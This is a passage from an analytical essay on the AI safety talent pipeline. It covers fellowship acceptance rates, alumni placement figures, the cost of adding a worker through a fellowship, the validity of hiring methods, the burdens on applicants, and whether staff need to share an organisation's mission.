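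MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the programme's seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last track, added in autumn 2026, is for people who want to start organisations or programmes, and its mentors include a founder of BlueDot.

These lists show what mentors offered, which may differ from what employers need. A mentor who studies interpretability will usually propose an interpretability project, whether or not anyone is hiring for it. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, despite broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected kind of work. Its author had finished Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university, and found the next stage much harder to reach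 than expected, having thought it would be fairly easy.

### Low acceptance rates and empty places

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation expect programmes for other kinds of work to train only about 300. The research figure is large for a field that employs perhaps a few thousand people. Even so, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's unpublished research.

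Acceptance rates vary between programmes. Pivotal usually accepts about 3% of applicants. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or roughly 5%. Larkin cites a guide from May 2026 that gives 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's programme. GovAI's figures for applications and places imply a rate of about 0.5%.

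These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship accepts 30 of them. Each fellowship's acceptance rate is 3%, but if no one takes more than one place, 150 people, or 15%, get in somewhere.

Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. At least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for policy work did so despite receiving plenty of applications. She thinks this may be because few applicants meet the basic requirements. If so, more advertising would mostly attract unqualified applicants.

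The programmes may also be rejecting people who would have done well. Staff who receive thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and Zurek notes that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately. Similar programmes, such as MATS and Astra, can look for different things, so one may reject an applicant who would suit the other.

Programmes could help rejected applicants by telling them where to try next. Zurek suggests that they list similar programmes in the rejection email, tell people who met the standard that they did, and let those who nearly got in skip the first stage elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a grid that sorts fellowships by how prepared an applicant should be and whether they want to do technical, policy or generalist work. The author used Claude to fill in the grid and admits that some placements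 are debatable, but even a rough grid would help someone who applied to MATS two years too early.

### Routes for experienced people

Student groups and short fellowships suit people in their twenties. The scarcest recruits are older, and they may have a family, and a career they would have to give up. Successif and High Impact Professionals, both donor-funded nonprofits, offer them career advice and events. Zurek thinks the field still needs an equivalent of student groups for experienced people. It would have to reach large numbers of them, let them gain experience and credibility, and then introduce them to employers.

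Some newer programmes pay enough to attract mid-career candidates. The MATS Residency offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to researchers who pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months, and takes up to 30 people a year. Anthropic pays established technical leaders to do research at the company for six weeks to six months. Both programmes are temporary, which may still put off some candidates.

Constellation, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, runs the Generator Residency with Kairos. The residency is open to any AI safety generalist and helps them start a new project. According to Larkin, it has already produced two other programmes: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy. Both programmes are for people employers say they lack. GovAI has opened a track in London for people who work in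 communications, policy, operations and programme management.

### Where the alumni work

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. It uses this record to advertise to new applicants. In 2024 MATS wrote that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, usually from public information, and the 80% figure may come from that research. If so, it is better evidence than a survey, because people who leave the field seldom answer surveys about it. But MATS has an interest in a high number, and the figure depends on which jobs are counted as AI safety work.

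MATS's earlier figures came from a survey in early to mid-2024, answered by 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% worked or interned in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently, which MATS added together to get 78%. Independent researchers may have a grant and a clear plan, or they may be looking for a job, so the 78% is not an employment rate.

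The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 54% who didn't reply worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

A later survey by MATS has the same weakness. It received 123 replies from alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents in AI safety organisations, with 50% to more than 80% in the text and between 83% and 100% for each cohort in the table. The results are best treated as an upper bound, as MATS advises.

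Some of the alumni who did best at finding jobs had been selected a second time. MATS found that 61% of the people in one of its extensions were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme, but there were only 36 of them, and they had already shown enough promise to be worth funding for longer.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and also arrived at about 80%. Clay had no stake in any one programme's success, but made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. Some participants were still doing their fellowships. Clay describes the results as a rough guide.

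The data are more reliable on how people move between programmes. Clay found that 21.5% of the participants had done at least one other fellowship. Only 12.4% had done one beforehand, so most were new to these fellowships. 11.1% did one afterwards, which may be a sensible way to gain experience or a sign that they couldn't find a job. Clay also estimated that about 30 participants, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies on teams not explicitly devoted to safety. A critic who thinks those companies are causing the danger might consider this a bad outcome.

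It is unlikely that 80% of the 2026 fellows will find work in AI safety, as that would mean at least 1,600 new workers in one year. Judging by McAleese's figures, the field has been growing by about 40% a year, which would add about 440 people to a field of 1,100, or 1,200 to a field of 3,000. Some people will be counted twice because they do two fellowships in the year, but probably too few to explain the difference. Unless employers hire much faster, a smaller share of fellows will get jobs than in the past. Zurek also expects short or remote programmes to place fewer people than MATS does.

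### Would they have come anyway?

A programme can place 80% of its fellows in jobs and still add almost nobody to the field, if most of them would have found such jobs anyway. Someone who beats 20 other applicants to a place at MATS is talented and determined, and might well have found a job in AI safety without it. Selecting harder makes this problem worse, because it raises both the share of fellows who get jobs and the share who didn't need help.

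In 2024, MATS asked its alumni what difference the programme had made, mainly to their publications. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure doesn't show how many chose the weaker answer, "possibly". Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. On jobs, 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress. People tend to be generous about a programme that paid them and introduced them to their friends, and they can only guess what they would have done without it.

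One MATS alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. Another thought they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, but wasn't sure whether that was a good thing. The programme discouraged at least one person, who came away feeling they had no place in the community.

BlueDot followed up 342 people who had taken its course in 2022. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety rose from 18 at the start to 123 later. Of the additional 105 people, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believed that most of these would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter it, and said that the course had helped them find useful work sooner.

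This suggests that the course brought in at most about a fifth of the people who joined the field after it, unless some of the 85 would have given up without it. It mostly helped people join sooner. BlueDot was judging its own course, but it had a record of each person's plans from before the course, which makes the result more credible than one based on alumni's memories.

80,000 Hours calculates that if BlueDot made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni in the field only 10% more likely to join, that would still be equivalent to almost 100 careers. The 10% is illustrative rather than measured, and 80,000 Hours uses the example to encourage readers to work in field-building.

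### What an added worker costs

The cost of adding one worker depends on three numbers:

cost per added worker = cost per fellow ÷ (share who get jobs × share of those who would not otherwise have entered)

MATS's advertisements give only part of the cost of a place. They list $1,250 a week for the stipend and $2,000 a week for computing, so a 12-week fellowship costs at least $39,000. Housing, meals, travel, offices and staff are extra, and might plausibly double that. The table uses both amounts and assumes that 80% of fellows get jobs in AI safety.

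| Share who would not otherwise have entered | At $39,000 per fellow | At $78,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $48,750 | $97,500 |
| 50% | $97,500 | $195,000 |
| 20% | $243,750 | $487,500 |
| 10% | $487,500 | $975,000 |
| 5% | $975,000 | $1,950,000 |

The estimated cost of adding a researcher through a fellowship varies twentyfold depending on the share of fellows who would not otherwise have entered the field, but only twofold depending on what the fellowship costs to run. If that share is 50%, a fellowship is a very cheap way to add a researcher, but at 5%, even the lower estimate would pay a senior researcher METR's top salary for nearly two years. Nobody has measured this share well for any fellowship. If the 20% from BlueDot's course also applied to MATS, each added worker would cost roughly $240,000 to $490,000, but MATS fellows are more committed when they apply, so MATS's share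 could well be lower.

A fellowship with a low share can still be valuable, because the calculation leaves out the benefits of getting people into the field sooner and improving their research. Suppose all the fellows who get jobs would have entered the field anyway, but a year later. At $39,000 per fellow and an 80% placement rate, each extra year of work costs $48,750. That is much less than a researcher's salary, and a donor who expects AGI by 2030 may value that year highly.

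The calculation is also too favourable because it assumes that a fellow who gets a job doesn't take it from somebody else. When employers have room for only a few juniors, one more good junior may displace another. In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a fellow more useful to any employer, whereas a better CV may only move them ahead of another applicant who would have done the job equally well.

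MATS could measure its effect much better by comparing the last applicants to get in with the first to miss out than by asking alumni. Its mentors rank applicants, and some who just miss an offer go on a waiting list, so the two groups should be similar in ability and commitment. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in AI safety two years later, MATS would have added 20 workers for every 100 fellows, at a cost of at least $195,000 per added worker. Some of the second group would have gone to Astra or Pivotal instead, so the comparison would show what MATS adds to the other fellowships, and could understate what all of them achieve together.

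## Why do organisations short of staff reject most applicants?

Coefficient Giving hoped to hire at least ten people in its spring 2026 round and received over 1,500 applications. Even if it had hired 20 people, it would have rejected almost 99% of the applications. Yet Muehlhauser had warned that the foundation routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned. Abraham Rowe's *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (2025) describes a similar pattern across effective altruism, where each role attracts hundreds or thousands of candidates, but employers are often unhappy with them and struggle to find the people they want.

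The number of rejections is a poor measure of how demanding an employer is, because it depends heavily on advertising. *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2022), together with the discussion that followed, reports that the Centre (CEA), which supports the movement's local groups and events, got 52 applications for one product manager job and 113 for a later one, after the advertisement reached job boards outside the movement. If CEA hired one person from each round, it would look about twice as selective the second time, although its staff said the standard had hardly changed.

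### Many applicants and an empty post

Many applicants may simply be unable to do the job, as Kairos and Constellation said of most people who apply for generalist posts.

Employers also have little time to find good applicants. Reading 1,500 applications at ten minutes each takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of one person's work, and that is only the first stage. Muehlhauser, explaining why Coefficient Giving didn't always hire its runners-up, acknowledged that it judged them "with limited investment by both us and the candidate". Some of those it judged below its standard would presumably have met it in a longer assessment. Rowe adds that organisations can't find or keep good recruiters, so some of this work probably falls to people hired to do something else.

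An employer may leave a post empty even when it has a promising candidate, because a bad hire can be worse than none. A struggling employee takes up the time of a supervisor who is already scarce, and colleagues may have to redo the work. How sure an employer should be before making an offer depends on what it could gain and lose:

minimum chance of success = loss from a bad hire ÷ (gain from a good hire + loss from a bad hire)

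Suppose a good grantmaker is worth $4.5 million in the first year, which was the cost of delaying $30 million of grants in the earlier example. If a bad one would cost $1 million in salary and managers' time, the foundation should hire anyone with at least an 18% chance of doing well. If a bad one would also waste $9 million on poor grants, the chance should be at least 69%. Critics who want Coefficient Giving to take more risks in hiring are therefore assuming that a manager would notice a poor grantmaker before that person had given out much money.

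### From the form to the trial

Most employers begin with a form and a CV, and keep the time-consuming stages for the few applicants who remain. These are the figures for CEA's first product manager hiring round.

| Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Application | 52 |
| Screening interview | 28 |
| Trial task | 20 |
| Interview with the personnel team | 7 |
| Work trial | 2 |
| Hired | 1 |

Most candidates spent little time applying because the short tasks came first. CEA estimated that people who got past the application form for one of its main vacancies spent an average of 1.9 hours on the later stages, although a work trial could take up to 40 hours.

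The application form itself can be demanding. In a rejection email from its 2026 round, which an applicant posted under Muehlhauser's appeal, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had helped people stand out to have been involved in AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, to be able to propose a plausibly important and neglected project, and to reason well about uncertainty and trade-offs in a short assignment.

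A work test comes next, or sometimes after a first interview. According to METR's *Careers* page, its candidates may face a coding test, one or more take-home tests, and technical and behavioural interviews, depending on the job. A behavioural interviewer asks what the candidate did in real situations, such as a disagreement with a colleague over how to run an experiment.

Employers then look for somebody who has worked with the candidate. The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave that person's opinion more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They found ordinary academic references of little use, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A known AI safety researcher who has supervised 20 fellows can say whether the candidate was better than the other 19. Even strong candidates from other fields usually have no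 such referee.

The last stage may be a paid trial. METR's is usually in person and lasts about two days. METR covers travel and, where visa rules allow, pays candidates for their time. A few days may be enough to see how an engineer approaches a coding problem, but Open Philanthropy once needed about two months to judge people for a job it had not yet fully defined.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

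Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* is the fullest account of such a hiring round. He ran the search for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which wanted generalists to evaluate its past grants and investigate the assumptions behind its choice of causes. Applicants went through a CV screen, three paid work tests, an interview and a three-month trial.

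One applicant put the number of applicants at "many hundreds" in a comment on the February 2019 post *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. Muehlhauser doesn't give a number.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Had a very strong CV and seemed to share the foundation's aims | More than 100 |
| Did best on the work tests | 58 |
| Received an invitation to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
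| Hired | 5 |

Four of the five came through the trial. The fifth had done so well on the work tests that Open Philanthropy skipped it.

The foundation gave everyone on the trial a salary and health insurance, and promised three months' severance to anyone it didn't hire. The twelve three-month trials added up to three years' pay. If all eight unsuccessful people received the severance, that added another two years' pay, so the foundation would have paid five years' salary to choose four employees. Some of the work done during the trials may have been useful, but this is an expensive way to hire. Karnofsky writes in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the search took the whole year and that Open Philanthropy didn't plan another trial programme of that size for 2019.

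Even so, the hiring committee usually couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that it could decide much sooner than four to six weeks. This was partly because the foundation had done little of this work before. It had no finished examples to show participants and few written guides, so they didn't know what a good report looked like or how theirs would be judged. They also found the programme more stressful than the organisers had expected.

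The work tests also had problems. Open Philanthropy borrowed some from GiveWell, which had refined them for years and knew what a good answer looked like, but these tests were less relevant to the job. A new test, in which applicants evaluated a possible grant, was closer to the real work. But it may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas, and Muehlhauser had no time to develop a better one.

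His main conclusion was that the foundation had strong applicants but a weak ability to assess and use them. He suspected that several of the people it rejected could excel there in future. Such an employer can turn away a hundred able candidates because it has no well-defined job for them to start, even if its standards are reasonable. More applicants wouldn't help it, but writing down what the job involves and training more people to supervise it probably would.

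Of the 58 people who did best on the tests, 90% had heard of the job through several sources connected to Open Philanthropy, and none came from emails to strangers. Favouritism can't fully explain this, since the graders didn't know whose tests they were marking. But familiarity with the movement's ideas may have helped on the new test, and Muehlhauser doesn't say what share of all applicants came through those sources. If it was also close to 90%, people who came through them did no better than anyone else. About 30% of the 58 needed a visa to work in the United States, which the foundation found fairly difficult to arrange that year.

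### How well does each method predict performance?

Psychologists judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For over 20 years many employers relied on a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and found that most were too high. Their 2023 article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new estimates side by side.

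| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The true correlation is below the figure in the last column in roughly one setting in ten. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on an agreed scale.

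The estimates fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues changed the correction for range restriction. An employer can measure performance only for the people it hires, who usually differ from one another less than the applicants did. A test therefore looks less useful among staff than it would among applicants. Earlier reviewers corrected for this using studies that had tested applicants, but about 80% of the studies had tested existing staff, whose employers had chosen them in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argue that these staff vary almost as much as applicants on the test, and that the usual correction therefore made many methods look better than they were. They made no correction where they had no good data on how much the range of scores had narrowed.

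*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that a lack of data doesn't mean there was nothing to correct. It cites older research in which the two kinds of study gave similar results. It also notes that the spread of scores among staff is typically about 70% of the spread among applicants on cognitive tests, compared with about 90% on personality tests. A standard correction for a spread of 70% would raise a correlation of 0.31 to about 0.42. If the paper is right, cognitive tests may predict performance about as well as structured interviews do, but no single method is very accurate on either side's figures.

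The easiest way for a small AI safety group to improve its hiring is probably to structure its interviews, which takes an afternoon of writing questions and agreeing on how to score the answers. On average, structured interviews predict performance about twice as well as unstructured ones. They also show a much smaller gap in scores between Black and White candidates than work samples or cognitive tests do, which matters to an employer that wants a more diverse staff, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018. Work samples are a little less accurate on average, but their accuracy varies less between settings. They suit experienced candidates better than beginners, who would learn the necessary skills on the job.

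Employers can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 with job performance across every combination of one to five common methods. Their table has no figures for references or paid trials, which AI safety employers rely on heavily. It also covers jobs of all kinds, and performance may be harder to predict in a job as loosely defined as the one Open Philanthropy was filling.

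### What a correlation of 0.4 means for an employer

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a large organisation, which scores them all and hires the top 30, or 3%. Assume that the applicants' scores and true performance both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and have a correlation of 0.4. A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.

The top 3% on any normally distributed score are on average 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is the correlation times that figure:

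0.4 × 2.27 ≈ 0.9 standard deviations above the average applicant

A person at that level would do better than about 82% of the pool, so the process is well worth having. However, the organisation hires only about 15% of the best 3% of applicants, or four or five people out of 30. About one in six of those it hires will perform worse than the average applicant.

| Correlation | Average performance of those hired, in standard deviations | Share of the true best 3% who are hired |
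|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 26% |

Some people in the field believe that a few researchers are far more productive than a bell curve would predict. If they are right, the loss from failing to hire those researchers is larger than it appears from these figures.

A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work. Even an applicant who belongs in the best 3% would have a 44% chance of being rejected by five such employers in a row, if the employers' mistakes were independent. The real chance is probably higher, because employers who ask similar questions tend to misjudge the same people.

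### Is the standard too high?

The same calculation supports the critics who want employers to hire further down the list. Because the test is so inaccurate, the next 30 people would be expected to perform only slightly worse than the first group, at about 0.7 standard deviations above the average rather than 0.9.

But hiring from either group may be risky if the job is hard enough. Suppose only people at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average applicant, about 7% of the pool, can do it without constant help. About 26% of the first group and 19% of the second would reach that level. An employer with a single overworked supervisor might reasonably decline to hire from either group without a trial. An employer with more supervisors could hire from both and keep those who did well.

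An employer could test whether its standard is too high by occasionally hiring a few people who fall just short of it and comparing them after a year with those who met it. If they did about as well, the employer has been leaving posts empty unnecessarily. It could also follow its rejected finalists. If most of them were doing well in similar jobs two years later, its assessments were probably at fault. Checking test scores against the performance of existing staff is less useful, because the staff all scored highly. A small organisation might find no correlation and wrongly abandon a good test.

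One commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal suggested that employers set a minimum standard and choose at random among everyone who meets it. Employers would then ignore any information in the scores about differences among those candidates. But when candidates' scores are almost equal, employers would lose little by choosing at random and would save several rounds of interviews. They would also get the comparison they need, since they would hire some people with lower scores than some of those they rejected.

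### What applicants give up

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is an anonymous account by someone who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. In 12 months the writer applied for 20 positions in effective altruism, several of them at research institutes and grantmakers, and received no offers. The applications took the equivalent of seven to eight weeks of full-time work. One, for a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. Two others took 32 hours each and ended after in-person trials. The writer received pay for four of the 20 applications.

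The author had understood from the movement's advice that employers were desperate for people and a job would be easy to get. With a more realistic idea of the odds, the author would have applied more selectively and looked sooner for biosecurity work outside the movement. Another reader reported more than 20 failed applications in seven months, along with worsening depression and anxiety.

Applicants who are rejected are more likely to write such a post than those who are hired. In the comments, someone who had applied to eight employers over about five months reported spending about 70 hours on applications, for which they received $1,530. A further work trial at CEA lasted a week and a half, paid about $1,500 and led to a job there. They thought the process was fair, and preferred work tests to interviews because the tests gave them something concrete to learn from.

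Muehlhauser replied to the original post that he was sorry, and that Open Philanthropy had turned down many people with impressive CVs. He also wanted people to keep applying. He wrote that an extra application didn't waste the foundation's time, because the foundation could always reject a larger share at each stage. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed. This argument is only about the burden on the employer, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that the burden on applicants was a separate matter.

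By 2026 some complaints were angrier. A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal objected that organisations urge people to apply even if they doubt their suitability, then blame the number of applications when they reject them. The commenter argued that an employer that expects 1,000 hours of AI safety experience should say so in its advertisement, and suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive. There is no evidence for the last claim, and Muehlhauser had said publicly that the foundation had too few applications. But he had not said how many applicants it expected to reject, so a candidate who answered the appeal and then received an email citing 1,500 applications could fairly feel misled.

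Some candidates also work unpaid to prove themselves. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (June 2026) describes a freelance web designer's six months of trying to enter the field. The designer redesigned pages for two organisations as a volunteer, took courses and attended a conference, and had promising leads but no contract. Advisers repeatedly suggested writing in public, which the designer thought was a poor use of time for anyone who doesn't want a writing job. Someone who hires generalists agreed, and said candidates should instead show success at the work they want to do. That is better advice, but people who need a salary have less time for unpaid projects.

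*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (July 2025) proposes that employers exhaust their personal contacts before advertising a job, and that they tell doubtful candidates not to bother applying. Such a warning could have deterred some of Open Philanthropy's best recruits in its 2018 round. Muehlhauser thought that three of the five people hired might not have applied without the foundation's encouragement, though by "might" he meant a chance of at least 25%, so the true number could be lower.

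### AI on both sides

AI has made applications much easier to write. The angry commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal had little sympathy for employers but assumed, without giving figures, that most of the applications they receive are now "AI slop" from people who know nothing about the field. Good candidates use the same tools, which may be the larger problem because it makes their written answers harder to tell apart from everyone else's. For example, Coefficient Giving looks for clear, information-dense writing in its short assignment, and a language model can produce that in seconds.

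Take-home tests are also less informative when applicants can use AI to complete them. An employer can allow AI and grade the result, which makes sense if employees will use it anyway, but then it needs a task on which good judgement still visibly improves the result. Otherwise it has to watch candidates work, question them about their answers or ask people who know them. Watching and questioning candidates takes more staff time, and asking people who know them favours candidates who already have friends in the field.

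Employers may also want AI to read applications, but Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was not yet enough evidence to say how newer tools, such as automated scoring of essays and recorded video interviews, compared with older methods. The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested were poor at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer, and might do no better with the project ideas that Coefficient Giving requests from applicants.

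An AI screen can also drive applicants away. According to a May 2026 headline on Fortune's *talent acquisition* page, nearly four in ten job candidates had left a hiring round because it required an AI interview. Experienced people with other options can most easily leave, and they are the people AI safety organisations lack most. Using AI to check facts, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in a country, is much less risky than using it to judge ability.

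### Proposed reforms

The simplest reform is to give candidates better information. The 2019 post proposed that employers state how many people applied last time, how many received a personal invitation and how long the whole process would take. Employers could also state their real minimum requirements, since "at least two years managing staff" would help a reader decide whether to apply far more than "strong leadership potential" does. Providing this information takes almost no effort, and it needn't discourage strong candidates who underrate themselves if the employer also writes to promising people individually.

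Employers can also reduce the time people spend on unsuccessful applications. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) recommends starting with a short stage and asking for more time only as an applicant's odds improve. Suppose 300 people apply and 30 go through to the second stage. The 270 people rejected would spend a total of 810 hours on a three-hour first stage, but only 90 hours on a 20-minute one. A shorter first stage may be less accurate, so an employer might let 50 people through instead of 30.

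Passing good runners-up to other employers has worked at least occasionally. The applicant who got a job at CEA had first applied to Open Philanthropy, which passed their name on with permission and saved them time by reusing tests they had done for GiveWell. After the 2018 round, Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest rejected applicants to other employers, although Muehlhauser expected to wait months to learn how many found jobs that way. Another reader of his 2026 appeal suggested sending people who nearly became grantmakers to programmes where they could make very small grants, and giving the best of them larger budgets over time. Coefficient Giving could then judge them by their grants instead of by a hypothetical exercise.

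*Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* (February 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which candidates would keep a single profile of their work history, test results and comments from earlier interviewers and career advisers. Several organisations would then recruit together, accept only as many people as they had jobs for, and match each person to a job. The paper cites an estimate by Rowe that about 20 organisations would use a shared system for at least some roles, and that it would save them 500 to 1,350 hours a year in total.

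That comes to no more than 68 hours a year for each organisation. The whole group would save less time than one full-time employee works in a year, so the system makes little sense unless it also saves applicants a lot of time. It might well do that, since hundreds of people would no longer have to answer the same questions for each employer. However, when Coefficient Giving, Rowe's company Good Structures and High Impact Professionals discussed a common application, they concluded that employers wanted such different things, even from operations staff, that it would be extremely hard to do well. The proposal's author disagrees, and thinks a common application would be worthwhile even if it produced slightly worse matches.

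A shared process would also spread each mistake to every employer that used it. In the example above, each employer misses 85% of the best applicants, but someone rejected by one can still succeed at another. If 20 employers rely on the same test, a candidate who has a bad day loses all 20 chances. If employers shared profiles but made their own assessments, they would avoid most of this risk but save less time.

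Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials purely for hiring. They thought these would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though less research would get done. Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy needed at least about four weeks to judge a generalist, but four weeks may be enough for better-defined jobs. The main drawback is that few people can leave a job for a month without knowing whether they will have another afterwards. Such trials would therefore suit recent graduates and people between jobs better than the experienced staff employers most want.

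Others asked for every fellow's mentor to complete a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. The mentor has already watched the fellow work for about three months, so this would take perhaps another hour and spare several employers a long assessment. Its value depends on mentors being willing to give low marks. A mentor who likes a fellow, or a programme that advertises how many of its alumni find jobs, has a reason to be generous. Programmes could limit this by asking mentors to rank fellows against others they have supervised, and by showing employers the full range of marks each mentor gives.

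## Must staff share the organisation's mission?

Many AI safety employers look for people who share their mission as well as having the right skills. It is difficult to test whether candidates agree with them about the risks of advanced AI, and requiring agreement rules out many of the experienced people these employers are short of.

### Work that is hard to check

Poor work is easier to detect in some jobs than in others. If an accountant forgets to pay the staff, everybody knows by the end of the month. But if an evaluator spends three weeks looking for dangerous behaviour in an AI model and finds none, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may have lost interest after the first week. The two reports could look identical, and a manager can't repeat three weeks of work to find out which happened.

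Bonuses wouldn't help much. An evaluator paid a bonus for each dangerous behaviour they found would have a reason to report trivial ones, and one paid a bonus per report would have a reason to write short ones. The employer therefore wants someone who keeps looking because they care about the answer.

*Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* gives animal welfare groups similar advice. It recommends weighing mission alignment alongside skills and experience in many jobs, especially for leaders and for work that is hard to monitor. It also argues that people who care deeply about a mission are more willing to challenge bad decisions. But someone who thinks their employer is helping to prevent human extinction may instead keep quiet about a bad manager for fear of damaging the organisation.

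Small teams also want people who already know the field, because nobody has time to teach them. That justifies requiring knowledge, which is different from agreement with the mission. An academic may know the research well and still think extinction very unlikely. Zurek had the opposite problem when she came to AI safety from organising an effective altruism group. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* she describes the road from there to useful field-building as "long and bumpy", and credits a six-month fellowship with giving her a mentor, contacts and time to learn. Employers can confuse knowledge with agreement, since many people who know the field learned about it from friends who were already worried about AI.

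### Which jobs need it?

Outsiders can do "hard ops" such as finance and law, as opposed to "soft ops" such as programme management, but the line between the two depends on the size of the organisation. Zurek writes that almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with AI safety, while a larger one has many that don't. Whoever does the accounts in a group of eight may also help to choose a new researcher, which an accountant in a group of 80 wouldn't need to do.

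The case for requiring agreement is strongest where poor work would go unnoticed for a long time.

| Job | Knowledge of AI safety needed | Agreement with the mission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant or employment lawyer | Little | Little, because others can check the work |
| Engineer who maintains testing software | Some | Little, because colleagues can test the code |
| Manager of a fellowship | A lot | Some, because the manager helps decide whom to train |
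| Grantmaker or research lead | A lot | A lot, because mistakes may take years to show |

Even in the last row, an employer may need less agreement than it thinks. A research lead who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could work as carefully as a colleague who puts it at 30%, if both think the question is important.

### Committed juniors and experienced outsiders

Zurek's impression is that organisations usually need senior operations staff with both experience and commitment, but mostly find candidates with only one of the two. Her evidence is anecdotal, though it fits what employers report about generalists.

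A research group of 15 people might have to choose between two candidates for head of operations. One is 24, ran a student AI safety group and has never managed a budget. The other has run operations for a hospital department of 200 and thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI. The first might miss a visa deadline, which would be expensive but obvious. The second would probably meet every deadline, but might fill the next fellowship with applicants who have impressive CVs and no interest in safety, and the director might not notice for a year.

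The group could hire the hospital manager and leave the choice of fellows to a researcher. The manager would then need little knowledge of AI at first and could learn more at work. But if the director would never let an outsider set strategy, the manager has no prospect of promotion and may leave on realising this. The group could also hire the younger candidate and pay an experienced operations director to advise them for a few hours a week. That is cheaper, but the candidate would still lack ten years' practice at handling difficult staff.

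For most groups of this size, the outsider looks like the better choice if they are curious about the field and willing to do the job as the director defines it. The group can teach a newcomer about AI safety in months, though some never learn it well. Experience of running an organisation takes years to gain, and few people in AI safety have it.

A commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, a discussion from 2024, disagreed that employers should give experience more weight. The commenter didn't think more experienced staff were the answer to some problems they knew of at Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. They also warned against confusing a person who sincerely tries to do their job well with one who professes to care about the mission and does nothing. That distinction weakens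 the case for mission alignment, because hospitals and audit firms also depend on conscientious work that nobody checks, and they find people to do it without asking them to share a theory about the future.

### How employers judge commitment

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot looked for people who could explain in their own terms why AI risk matters, and preferred those whose career choices reflected this. They couldn't match the pay of large technology companies, so they wanted people with motives besides money. BlueDot adds that employers see its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, though it was promoting the course when it said this.

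A candidate can imitate much of this. Thirty hours is not much time to spend to get a job, and an applicant can learn the vocabulary from a few podcasts or have a language model write a convincing statement of concern. Evidence of commitment is useful only if uncommitted people are much less likely than committed people to have it. The table shows why, using an invented pool of 100 applicants, 30 of whom are committed.

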